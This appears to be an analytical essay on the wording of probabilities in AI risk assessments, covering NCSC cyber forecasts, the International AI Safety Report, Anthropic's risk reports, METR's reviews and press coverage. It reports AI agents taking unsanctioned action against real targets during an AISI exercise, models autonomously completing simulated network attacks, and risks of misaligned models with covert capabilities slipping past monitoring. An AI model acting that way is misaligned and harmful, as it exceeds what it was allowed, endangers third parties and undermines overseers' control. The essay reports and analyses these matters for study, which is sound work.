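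Other expressions are on neither scale. In 2024 the NCSC wrote that AI "has the potential to" generate malware that "could" evade detection, if attackers trained it on good data. It also wrote of "a realistic possibility that these factors may become less important", which combines two expressions of uncertainty, a practice Kent wanted writers to avoid. In 2025 it wrote that "there is a risk that developers will prioritise" fast releases over security. "Risk" could refer to the probability of that happening or to the harm it would do, and the sentence doesn't indicate how large either is.

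The most common departure from the scale is again an unqualified "will". One sentence in the 2025 assessment calls fully automated attacks "unlikely", and the next reads, "Skilled cyber actors will need to remain in the loop." "Unlikely" means a 25–35 per cent chance that somebody develops attacks that need no human, so there is the same chance that skilled people will not need to remain in the loop. The analysts presumably meant the second sentence to explain the first, but it turns a probability of about 70 per cent into a certainty. A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean that the possibility can be dismissed can cite the second sentence in support.

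### What "unlikely to 2027" commits the analysts to

The NCSC judged fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely", which on the Yardstick means a chance of between one in four and one in three. That is a high probability for a serious danger, even if the word sounds reassuring.

The deadline is ambiguous. "To 2027" could mean up to the start of 2027, about 20 months after publication, or up to the end of it, about 32 months. If the chance is 30 per cent by the end of 2027 and the same in every month, it is only about 20 per cent by the start:

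1 − 0.7^(20/32) = 0.20

On the Yardstick, that is "highly unlikely". If AI improves over the period, more of the risk falls in the later months, and the figure for the start of 2027 is even lower. In early December 2026, the forecast therefore has either less than a month or more than a year left.

### Later evidence on automated attacks

AI became much better at such attacks after May 2025. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests advanced models, times how long human experts need for cyber-security tasks and estimates the longest task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. For Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) says that the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

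The revision changes forecasts substantially. From May 2025 to the end of 2026, the length of the tasks would grow about 6-fold if it doubled every eight months and about 19-fold if it doubled every 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend. They completed almost all of the longest tasks, so the test could no longer measure their limits. AISI warns that the test has only six tasks of eight hours or more and that the trend is not a prediction.

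AISI also runs simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a company network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose as the models used more computing power and showed no sign of levelling off. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the new model was an improvement on earlier ones. A later version of the model completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

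The models carried out these attacks without human help, but the networks were small and had no active defence, and the models started with access already gained for them. AISI notes that the results do not show how the models would perform against defended systems. Tests by the security company Irregular are more realistic in one respect, because they use current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success on the easy tasks rose from 14 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for its successor.

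In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI cyber-security exercise. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* quotes the institute as finding that the attempts failed and that it had no evidence of real-world harm. AISI also cautioned that the test's design had encouraged the behaviour.

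Attackers were also using AI agents by then. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed the rise partly to cheap, capable models that anyone can download, but added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new capability.

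Whether any of this is a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced" attack depends on what each word means.

| Evidence from 2026 | Human involvement | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's simulated attacks | none during the attack | small, undefended networks, with access already gained | completed in up to 6 of 10 attempts |
| The July incident at AISI | none, and nobody had approved the actions | real people and organisations | the attempts failed |
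| Attacks the NCSC reported in November | attackers using AI agents, with an unknown amount of supervision | organisations in several sectors | incidents, but no new capability |

None of the three cases clearly meets the NCSC's description. The simulated attacks were automated but not end to end, the July actions had real targets but did not succeed, and the November attacks were real but apparently not advanced. The gaps are much narrower than in May 2025, though, and an analyst with this evidence in December 2026 would find it hard to defend "unlikely" for a forecast running to the end of 2027.

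### Why one attack would not refute the forecast

A fully automated advanced attack before the deadline would not by itself show that the NCSC had been wrong, though many people would draw that conclusion. About three in ten events with a 30 per cent chance do happen.

The attack would still be some evidence against the forecast. Imagine a reader who thinks it equally plausible that the evidence available in May 2025 justified a figure of 30 per cent or one of 80 per cent. After the attack, the probability that 80 per cent was the right figure becomes:

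(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73

The higher figure is now more likely to be right, but it is far from certain. If the deadline passes without an attack, the same calculation gives 22 per cent, which does not prove that the analysts were right either.

A researcher could learn more by scoring many of the NCSC's forecasts together, as Mandel and Barnes did with Canadian intelligence forecasts. The two assessments contain only two "unlikely" judgements, far too few to test. They contain many more "almost certain" judgements, but most describe trends so broad that being right about them would reveal little about the analysts' skill.

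Scoring also requires a clear outcome. The 2024 judgement that "more advanced uses" of AI were unlikely before 2025 reached its deadline long ago, yet nobody can score it without first deciding which uses count as advanced. The 2025 forecast leaves at least four questions open:

- Does an attack count as fully automated if a person chose the target or set up the tools?
- Must it begin outside the network and break in, or may someone provide access?
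- Does "advanced" describe the method, or the strength of the defences it overcomes?
- Does "development" mean that the capability exists in a laboratory, or that somebody has used it?

A more precise version might read: "By 31 December 2027, an AI system will break into an organisation that has working security monitoring and achieve its operator's aim there, with no human action after the choice of target." The NCSC could give this a probability and later check whether it happened. It would also have to name who decides whether it had happened, because victims may keep an attack secret and investigators may not be able to tell how much a human helped. This wording would miss some dangerous cases, such as attacks where a person intervened once. An agency can cover those cases with two or three separate forecasts, each with its own probability.

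### The forecasts for 2028

The NCSC has since extended its forecasts to 2028 in two November 2026 publications, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and its annual review, which appeared on 3 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the agency considers it "highly likely" (an 80–90 per cent chance on the Yardstick) that by 2028 critical national infrastructure will suffer a ransomware attack involving AI-powered malware. It gives the same probability to China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in cyber operations by then.

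In 2025 the agency mostly reserved its high probabilities for general trends. It now gives one of the highest terms on the scale to a specific and severe event, a ransomware attack on essential services. This forecast is easier to check than a statement that systems will become "more vulnerable", although people could still disagree about how much AI malware must use to count as "AI-powered".

The November forecast gives a much higher probability than one from June, but the two concern different events. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the defence institute's account of a lecture by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, reports the June forecast that by 2028 attackers would "likely" use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology "at scale" across critical infrastructure. That would require many successful intrusions, whereas a single ransomware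 attack would fulfil the November forecast, so it makes sense that the November probability is higher.

Horne also used terms outside the scale when he launched the review. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that he warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. "Real prospect" is hard to turn into a number, as was "serious possibility" in the 1951 estimate on Yugoslavia.

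Even a term from the scale can mislead in a summary. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the review, begins by stating that AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". If the Yardstick applies, there is a 25–35 per cent chance that AI will fundamentally change what hostile states and criminals want. The agency may believe that, but it seems more probable that the writer meant "unlikely" in its everyday sense of "probably won't".

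### A Canadian comparison

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *National Cyber Threat Assessment 2025-2026* also includes a probability scale. The assessment covers threats of all kinds, including criminals' use of AI. Its top band, as reproduced by the security website Breached.company, defines "almost certain" as 95–100 per cent, while the Yardstick's equivalent stops short of 100. The next term down is "very likely", as on the US scale; the British term is "highly likely".

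The Canadian scale is also in a different place from the NCSC's, which comes before the judgements. Communications Security Establishment Canada (2024), the centre's parent agency, put the key judgements on page 5 of the assessment and the section on estimative language on page 7, so an official who reads only the key judgements never reaches the definitions. The experiments on scales suggest that printing the range in each sentence works better than either arrangement.

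The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) returned to the subject in June of that year and described the danger as a change in likelihood. It wrote that, because of AI, defenders may sometimes have only hours to react where they used to have days or weeks, and that this "increases the likelihood of successful cyber attacks". That statement would fit an increase from 5 to 6 per cent or from 20 to 60 per cent. Readers cannot use the centre's printed scale to judge which is closer, because it defines levels of likelihood, not changes in them.

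## AI risk reports without a shared scale, 2024 to 2026

British and Canadian analysts already had a probability scale when they began to write about AI. The *International AI Safety Report* is written by scientists who belong to no intelligence agency and inherited no scale. It grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has chaired all three editions: an interim one in May 2024 and full ones in January 2025 and February 2026. Each edition has a glossary at the back, but in the summaries, the main statements about risk use words such as "likely" or "plausible" without a probability range beside them. Experiments with other scales suggest that few readers would turn to the back for one.

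### Disagreement about loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) listed large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control as risks that "could emerge", and added that their likelihood "is debated among researchers". Because one sentence covers all four risks, a reader cannot tell whether researchers were as divided about hacking as about loss of control.

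The interim edition does explain where the disagreement often comes from. Researchers have different expectations about what society will do to limit the risks, how well those steps will work, and how fast AI will advance. Two of them may therefore agree about the danger under any given conditions and differ only about which conditions will hold. Suppose both put the chance of losing control at 1 per cent if governments require strong safeguards and 20 per cent if they don't. The first thinks strong safeguards are 90 per cent likely, and the second thinks they are 10 per cent likely:

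First researcher: 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.029

Second researcher: 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.181

The second figure is six times the first, although the two agree completely about the technology. A minister has some influence over whether the safeguards exist, so she would learn more from the 1 and 20 per cent figures than from either total, and much more than from hearing that researchers disagree.

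*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) described broad consensus that the AI of the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but opinion about the next several years varied greatly. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because of the severity of the outcome. This shows the range of opinion, but not how many experts held each view or what probabilities they had in mind. "Implausible" could mean 1 in 100 to one expert and 1 in a million to another.

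Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state without qualification in their summary that current systems "lack the capabilities" to pose such a risk. The 2025 edition had presented this as something experts broadly agreed on, but the new wording sounds certain, like the unqualified "will" in American estimates. The statement covers only the present, and a reader who takes it as a forecast may dismiss the risk too readily, because systems may gain the missing capabilities within months.

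Bengio had already faced this problem with the 2025 edition. Writing ended on 5 December 2024, and before publication OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had done much better than any earlier model on several hard tests. Bengio added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written.

A reader can infer from "experts disagree" that informed people hold each view, so none of the views is obviously absurd, but not that the experts are evenly split or that the truth lies halfway between them. "Some" experts may mean three people or sixty. Readers who doubt the risks and readers who worry about them can each accurately quote the experts they prefer.

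### What "plausible" leaves open

The pace of AI progress matters for every other risk in the report. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that by 2030 it was "plausible" that progress could slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically. These outcomes cover nearly every possibility, so almost nothing that happens could prove the sentence wrong. The two invented forecasts below are very different, yet the sentence is equally compatible with both.

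| Outcome by 2030 | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress slows or plateaus | 80% | 5% |
| Progress continues at current rates | 15% | 35% |
| Progress accelerates dramatically | 5% | 60% |

The word "plausible" could justify two different plans. A government that believed A could reasonably let its regulators take five years over new rules, while one that believed B would want emergency powers ready much sooner.

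The sentence is still informative about causes. Shortages of data or energy might slow progress, and AI systems that speed up AI research might accelerate it. Officials who know this can monitor electricity supply and the share of research that AI does. "Plausible" then works much like Kent's unmodified "possible", as a prompt to make contingency plans when nobody can give odds. Bengio and colleagues did not write that the three outcomes are about equally likely, but readers who don't know that convention may suppose so.

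The 2024 edition reported two camps on the same question. According to Bengio, some experts thought a slowdown "by far most likely", while others thought extremely rapid progress "possible or likely". The two camps may not disagree. Someone who puts a slowdown at 80 per cent and extremely rapid progress at 5 per cent could belong to both, because a 5 per cent chance still counts as possible. "Possible or likely" also groups that person with someone who puts extremely rapid progress at 70 per cent. The 2026 wording avoids presenting compatible views as opposed, but it no longer mentions that some experts had a definite view.

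### "Could not rule out"

Several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, as Bengio and colleagues put it, testing beforehand "could not rule out the possibility" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The phrase describes a test result without indicating how reliably the tests clear harmless models, so readers cannot tell from it how probable the danger is.

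Suppose that, before testing, there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would give novices meaningful help. The test fails to clear 95 per cent of dangerous models. It is also so strict that it fails to clear 60 per cent of harmless ones. If it fails to clear this model, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes:

(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60) = 0.15

If a better test fails to clear only 5 per cent of harmless models, the same result means much more:

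(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.68

In both cases, the company could truthfully report that testing could not rule out the danger. Reading that statement as a warning of a 68 per cent probability would be alarmist in the first case, and reading it as a routine disclaimer would be dismissive in the second.

Readers trained on intelligence estimates could also misread the sentence about biological weapons. If they remember how the National Intelligence Council defined "we cannot rule out", they would take it to mean that the companies thought such help improbable. The companies may have thought so, but they didn't state it.

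The phrase "we could not rule it out" works better as an explanation of a decision. If a mistake could lead to a biological attack, a developer has good reason to add safeguards at a probability of 15 per cent, or even 1 per cent, without waiting until the danger is likely. The phrase is an honest account of that standard, but it causes problems when someone repeats it as a finding about the model.

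A statement can also be so evenly balanced that it conveys nothing about likelihood. In the note on o3, Bengio wrote that there was no information "to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". This would have been equally true of a harmless model and a very dangerous one, though it was probably the most anyone outside OpenAI could have written in January 2025.

### Why the scientists write this way

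In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI advances quickly while evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait. If the report had given a probability for loss of control, such as 8 per cent, no record of past cases or agreed method would have supported the figure. It would also have been unclear whose estimate it was, because more than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, over 100 experts guided it, and a disclaimer warns that it does not necessarily represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any government.

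Admitting disagreement also has some merit. "Experts disagree" is vague, but it does not hide a split as "serious possibility" did in 1951.

One argument against using probability words without a scale is that it works against the report's purpose. According to Bengio and colleagues, governments started the report so that institutions facing AI risks could "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". Readers cannot do that if they have to guess the likelihood. The IPCC also has many authors and answers to many governments, yet it ties its words to numbers. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the IPCC has long temperature records and physical models to work from, but a scale does not require a number for every judgement. The writers could use ranges where they have evidence and keep "possible" for the rest, as Kent proposed.

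Disagreement among experts is not a good reason to leave out numbers, because numbers describe disagreement well. A report could state that 50 of 100 experts put the probability of a danger at 1 per cent and the other 50 put it at 20 per cent. The reader would then know how many experts held each view and how far apart the views were.

Bengio and colleagues move some way towards this in the 2026 edition. To make the range of outcomes more specific, they use new scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and new work by the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies forecasts. Numerical forecasts of a danger without precedent, such as loss of control, can show what experts believe but not which of them are right.

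The same edition has a narrower scope than the previous one, partly to complement the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Many governments will read both bodies' work. If the two bodies use "likely" for different probability ranges, those governments will have the same problem that British officials already have with NATO's "highly likely".

### "Low" and "very low" in developers' reports

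AI companies use a much smaller vocabulary. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (October 2025) considered whether the company's models might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend. They concluded there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

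METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the claim in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which quotes Anthropic's explanation that the phrase means the models "do not pose a significant risk" of such actions. Anthropic thus explained one adjective with another. It also changed the subject slightly, because whether a risk is significant depends on how much risk somebody will accept. A company could call a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe insignificant and a critic could call it intolerable while both agreed on the probability.

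In the experiments on climate forecasts, British readers took "the likelihood is low" to mean about 18 per cent. No company would release a model that it thought had an 18 per cent chance of contributing to a catastrophe and call the risk low, so the word must mean a much smaller probability in these reports, which don't specify one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers four kinds of threat over 186 pages. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for cyber-security readers, the main change was that the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic noted that the evidence could still support the old rating. The new rating could reflect a tenfold rise in risk, if "very low" meant 1 in 10,000 and "low" means 1 in 1,000, or almost no rise, if the company was being more cautious about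 a borderline case.

Even attentive readers can lose track of which words a report used. The blog post reports that the rating for automated research, the danger that AI will carry out research and development by itself, "stays at" low. But METR (2026), which reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, gives the earlier rating as "very low". If METR is right, this rating also rose, and the blog post overlooks the change.

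### The number behind "low"

The August report has a section of definitions and a long chain of graded claims. One of them is that a severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four narrower claims:

| Basis for the claim | Anthropic's grade for unknown misalignment |
|---|---|
| Experience with earlier Anthropic models | unlikely |
| Experience with adversarially designed training | somewhat unlikely |
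| The particular training these models received | somewhat unlikely |
| The company's tests of the models' alignment | unlikely |

Four weaker judgements can support a stronger one, but only if they rest on separate evidence. Suppose a reader starts from even odds, and each line of evidence alone would bring the probability down to 30 per cent ("unlikely") or 40 per cent ("somewhat unlikely"). In odds, these are 3 to 7 and 2 to 3. If the four lines are independent, she can multiply the odds:

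3/7 × 2/3 × 2/3 × 3/7 = 4/49

Odds of 4 to 49 are a probability of about 7.5 per cent, or "very unlikely" on the US scale. If all four lines reflect the same evidence, the probability stays at 30 per cent, or "unlikely". The lines of evidence probably overlap in part, since what a company learns from earlier models shapes the tests it gives to later ones. The final grade therefore depends on a judgement about how much they overlap, which the verbal grade does not show.

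Anthropic also claims that catastrophic harm from such misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". If that means 60 per cent, and the misalignment has a probability of 7.5 per cent, the chance of a misaligned model whose harm goes unmitigated is 0.075 × 0.4, or 3 per cent. The chance of an actual catastrophe would be smaller, because the model would also have to be able to cause one and try to. These figures are invented, and Anthropic may have had much lower ones in mind. But a reader who gives the company's words roughly their official American meanings can reach what most people would call a low risk of catastrophe only by relying heavily on the chance that the model could not cause one or would not try.

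Other claims in the chain say that "expected harm" is low. Expected harm is likelihood multiplied by severity, so "low" could describe either a likely nuisance or a very improbable disaster. These call for different precautions, and the word doesn't show which one the company means.

### The reason behind "low"

Two developers could assign the same probability to a catastrophe for opposite reasons. In this invented example, a catastrophe happens only if the model is misaligned, can cause one and gets past the safeguards.

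| | Model is misaligned | A misaligned model is capable enough | Safeguards fail | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 50% | 1% | 50% | 0.25% |
| Developer B | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |

Both developers can write that the risk is low. Suppose each then trains a new model with a 50 per cent chance of being capable enough, and nothing else changes. Developer B's risk stays at 0.25 per cent, while Developer A's rises fiftyfold, from 0.25 to 12.5 per cent. A government told only that the risk was low would have had no warning of that increase.

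METR's view of Anthropic resembles Developer A's position in this respect. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk had been low in July. They agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, either of which would undermine METR's main reason for agreeing.

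Jurkovic and colleagues also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their own review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, but it removed nothing.

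The two halves of the verdict are consistent. In the language of intelligence estimates, METR agreed about the likelihood but had doubts about analytic confidence. How well these fit together depends on the probability, which was not given. Low confidence is compatible with a 10 per cent risk, but it is hard to reconcile with a risk of 1 in 10,000, which implies near-certainty that the harm will not occur. Readers who remember only one half will disagree about what METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, included both in a heading, "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low", although "affirms" is stronger than a best guess and the heading omits the reason.

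Seven months earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) had given a different reason for agreeing that the risk from the model Claude Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". METR would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence about a released model, but a company cannot have it before release.

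A reviewer can also reject the argument for a rating without rejecting the rating itself. In its review of the February report's section on automated research, METR did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was "very low". A hurried reader might mistake this for a judgment that the risk was high.

The reasons for a judgement are sometimes secret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it "plausible" that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Plausible" is more informative here than in the scientists' sentence about progress, because it applies to only one answer to a yes-or-no question, but it could still mean 20 per cent or 60 per cent.

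METR saw a great deal of private data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic explained that the material could speed up other developers, which is a real concern. METR partly made up for the loss by listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but the public still cannot examine the grounds for the word used to describe the risk. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it might not have settled the matter.

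Comparing companies is harder still, since each could mean something different by "low". For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. A single assessor can at least try to use a word the same way for all four companies.

A company could make its rating much clearer without publishing any secrets, so that critics would know what claim they were disputing. For example, it might write: "We put the chance that this model contributes to a catastrophe in the next year below 1 in 1,000, mainly because it cannot yet work undetected for long. We have low confidence in this figure, and will withdraw it if a model passes our test of covert work."

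## How AI assessments come to be read as alarm or as reassurance

Many people learn about an official assessment from a press release, a minister's speech or a news story. Each of these can change the stated probability before it reaches readers, who may then misinterpret it as well.

### The ransomware forecast of 2024

In January 2024 the NCSC used different probability terms for two related forecasts. It said AI would "almost certainly" (at least 95 per cent on the Yardstick) increase the overall volume and impact of cyber attacks. It said AI would "likely" (55–75 per cent) contribute to the threat from ransomware, which criminals use to lock an organisation's data and demand payment.

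The NCSC's own press release blurred its forecast for attacks overall with its forecast for ransomware. It said that AI would almost certainly increase attacks "including ransomware", and then that easier access for novice criminals "will contribute" to the ransomware threat. The headline used "expected to rise", and a quotation from James Babbage of the National Crime Agency used "likely to increase", so a journalist could find four versions of the ransomware forecast on one page. But a near-certain increase in attacks overall doesn't imply a near-certain increase in each kind of attack.

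Several headlines removed the assessment's uncertainty. The Independent's *AI will increase global ransomware threat, UK cyber security chiefs warn* added 25 to 45 percentage points to the NCSC's "likely", if "will" means certainty. Reuters' *AI rise will lead to increase in cyberattacks, GCHQ warns* (2024) added at most five, because it was about attacks in general, which the NCSC gave a probability of at least 95%. The article kept "likely" for ransomware. Firstpost's *British spy agency warns rapid development of AI will cause massive increase* gave the increase a size that the assessment never gives. Its text called a surge in attacks only "likely", so the article exaggerated the size of the increase and understated its probability.

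Other publications also weakened the forecasts. CDO Magazine's *AI to Help Cyber Criminals Execute More Frequent Attacks* (2024) described AI as "likely" to increase the frequency and impact of attacks, which the NCSC had called almost certain. National Law Review's *UK National Cyber Security Centre Warns Ransomware Threat Expected to Rise* (2024) quoted that judgement correctly but used "likely" for the effect on social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which the NCSC had also called almost certain. Each change lowers the officially defined probability by 20 to 45 percentage points, about as much as The Independent's headline raised it.

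TechRepublic's *UK Study* included "May Increase Ransomware Threat" in its headline, but also reported that attackers' use of generative AI was "not likely to occur until 2025". The NCSC had said this only about more advanced uses, and thought that attackers of every kind were already using AI.

The press release was also reassuring. Lindy Cameron, then the NCSC's chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary" and said it would not transform the risks in the near term. The assessment had assumed no breakthrough in transformative AI, but the press release left that assumption out, so her statement looked unconditional.

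A forecast can also be recorded as harm that has already occurred. OECD's *UK NCSC warns AI-enabled ransomware surge* (2024), an entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, classes one news article about the warning as an incident because the harm is "realized, not just potential". The label is defensible because the article mentioned past scams, but someone searching the database could mistake the two-year forecast for a past event.

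### Critical systems in 2025

The NCSC's press release for the next assessment, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, looks plainly exaggerated. The NCSC had judged that there was only "a realistic possibility" (40 to just under 50 per cent) that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027, and only if defences lagged or stayed the same. The press release omits both the probability term and the condition.

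Other judgements in the assessment support the headline, though. The analysts thought it "highly likely" that faster exploitation of known flaws would contribute to an increased threat to critical national infrastructure. They were almost certain that the growing use of AI in that infrastructure gave attackers more targets. "At increased risk" is a fair summary of those two judgements. A critic who checked the headline only against the "realistic possibility" sentence would be wrong to accuse the press office of inventing it.

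One sentence further down cannot be defended this way. The analysts wrote that "there is a risk" that AI developers will put fast releases ahead of security, but in the press release developers "will almost certainly" do so. The nearest "almost certainly" in the assessment is in the heading above, where it applies to the opportunities that poor security gives attackers. The press officer may have moved the phrase from those opportunities to the developers' behaviour that creates them. The agency that wrote the assessment thus attached a probability of at least 95 per cent to a statement that originally had none.

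Four trade and business press articles used the critical-systems sentence: Electronic Specifier's *NCSC warns that AI will lead to more cyber attacks*, UKAuthority's *NCSC sounds warning over AI threat to critical national infrastructure*, City AM's *AI risks creating a cyber crunch for the UK's national infrastructure* and ISMS.online's *Where AI threats are heading and what to do about them*. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* left the sentence out, though it quoted other judgements accurately.

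| Article | "Realistic possibility" | Condition that defences lag | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic Specifier | kept | kept | by 2027 |
| UKAuthority | kept | dropped | by 2027 |
| City AM | kept, in a quotation from an NCSC director | missing from the quotation, though the opening has "unless urgent steps are taken" | "within the next two or three years" |
| ISMS.online | dropped | dropped | by 2027 |

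ISMS.online wrote that skilled attackers would develop new exploits, "making critical systems more vulnerable by 2027". It stated this as fact, although the NCSC had given it only a conditional chance of less than half. But ISMS.online also wrote that a digital divide "may grow", when the NCSC was almost certain of one. A writer trying to alarm readers would be unlikely to have weakened that forecast, so carelessness seems a better explanation than bias.

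The minister who launched the assessment changed its stated likelihood very little. In *Cyber is a poster child for growth*, McFadden (2025) told the conference that the assessment "shows AI is going to increase" the frequency and intensity of attacks. "Is going to" implies certainty, which is at most five percentage points above the assessment's "almost certainly". Davey (2025), in *Britain to face more cyberattacks as AI adoption grows, minister says*, then reported an increase in the number and "sophistication" of attacks. More intense attacks need not be more sophisticated, and the analysts expected attackers mostly to improve their existing techniques.

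### One scientific report, several leads

Writers covering the 2026 International AI Safety Report differed mainly in what they put first. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) opened with the judgement that the trajectory of AI is "deeply uncertain". Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), based on an interview with the report's chair, opened with risks "once considered fantastical" that are quickly becoming reality. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) said in its headline that existing safety practices are insufficient, whereas Bengio and colleagues call them insufficient but improving.

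None of these openings contradicts the others. The scientists gave no overall likelihood for the gravest risks, so editors had to choose the main finding themselves. Even the official announcement, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), has no judgement of likelihood in its headline. A ranked list of judgements would probably have made the coverage more similar, but the NCSC's experience suggests that the coverage would still have varied.

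Milmo (2026), in *'Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions'*, kept most of the report's qualifications. He wrote that AI agents could not yet act on their own for long enough to make loss of control real, but added the report's warning that this time was "lengthening rapidly". On biological weapons, he kept the companies' statement that they had been unable to rule out their models helping novices, and added that some studies found substantial help but needed confirmation. *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), published by the anonymous website Intelligibberish, reduced the findings on biological weapons to "models can now assist with bioweapon development".

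Numbers can alarm or reassure too. Milmo reported that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT users, or about 490,000 people a week, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. The two figures describe the same finding, since 0.07 per cent of 700 million is 490,000. The problem would look much smaller in a report that gave only the percentage than in one that gave only the total.

### April 2026

Two publications drew nearly opposite conclusions from the page where the AISI published its first tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute wrote that it "cannot say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

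Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* put "unprecedented" in quotation marks, although the word isn't in the institute's post. The description is fair, since no earlier model had finished the simulation. But the article left out the institute's sentence about well-defended systems and the model's failure to complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant.

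In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn reported that one test had no defenders and that in the industrial simulation the model got stuck on ordinary office technology before it reached the industrial systems. He still drew more reassurance from the results than these limits allow. He wrote that the model's performance "fell short of the AI‑doomsday scenario" that its developer had implied, but a test without defenders can't show that a model would fail against them. Although he acknowledged that the failed simulation settled nothing about industrial systems, he offered it as a possible "reality check".

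He also wrote that the model "only" succeeded 3 times in 10. For an attacker who can try again, that is a high rate. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in five is:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

Against a defended network, the first failure might set off an alarm and end the attack, so the figure applies only to targets as weak as the simulated one.

Some readers reported both the alarming and the reassuring parts of the assessment. *That Mythos moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, said the evaluation supported a position "between hype and dismissal", and listed the missing defences alongside the drop in time for skilled tasks from days to hours.

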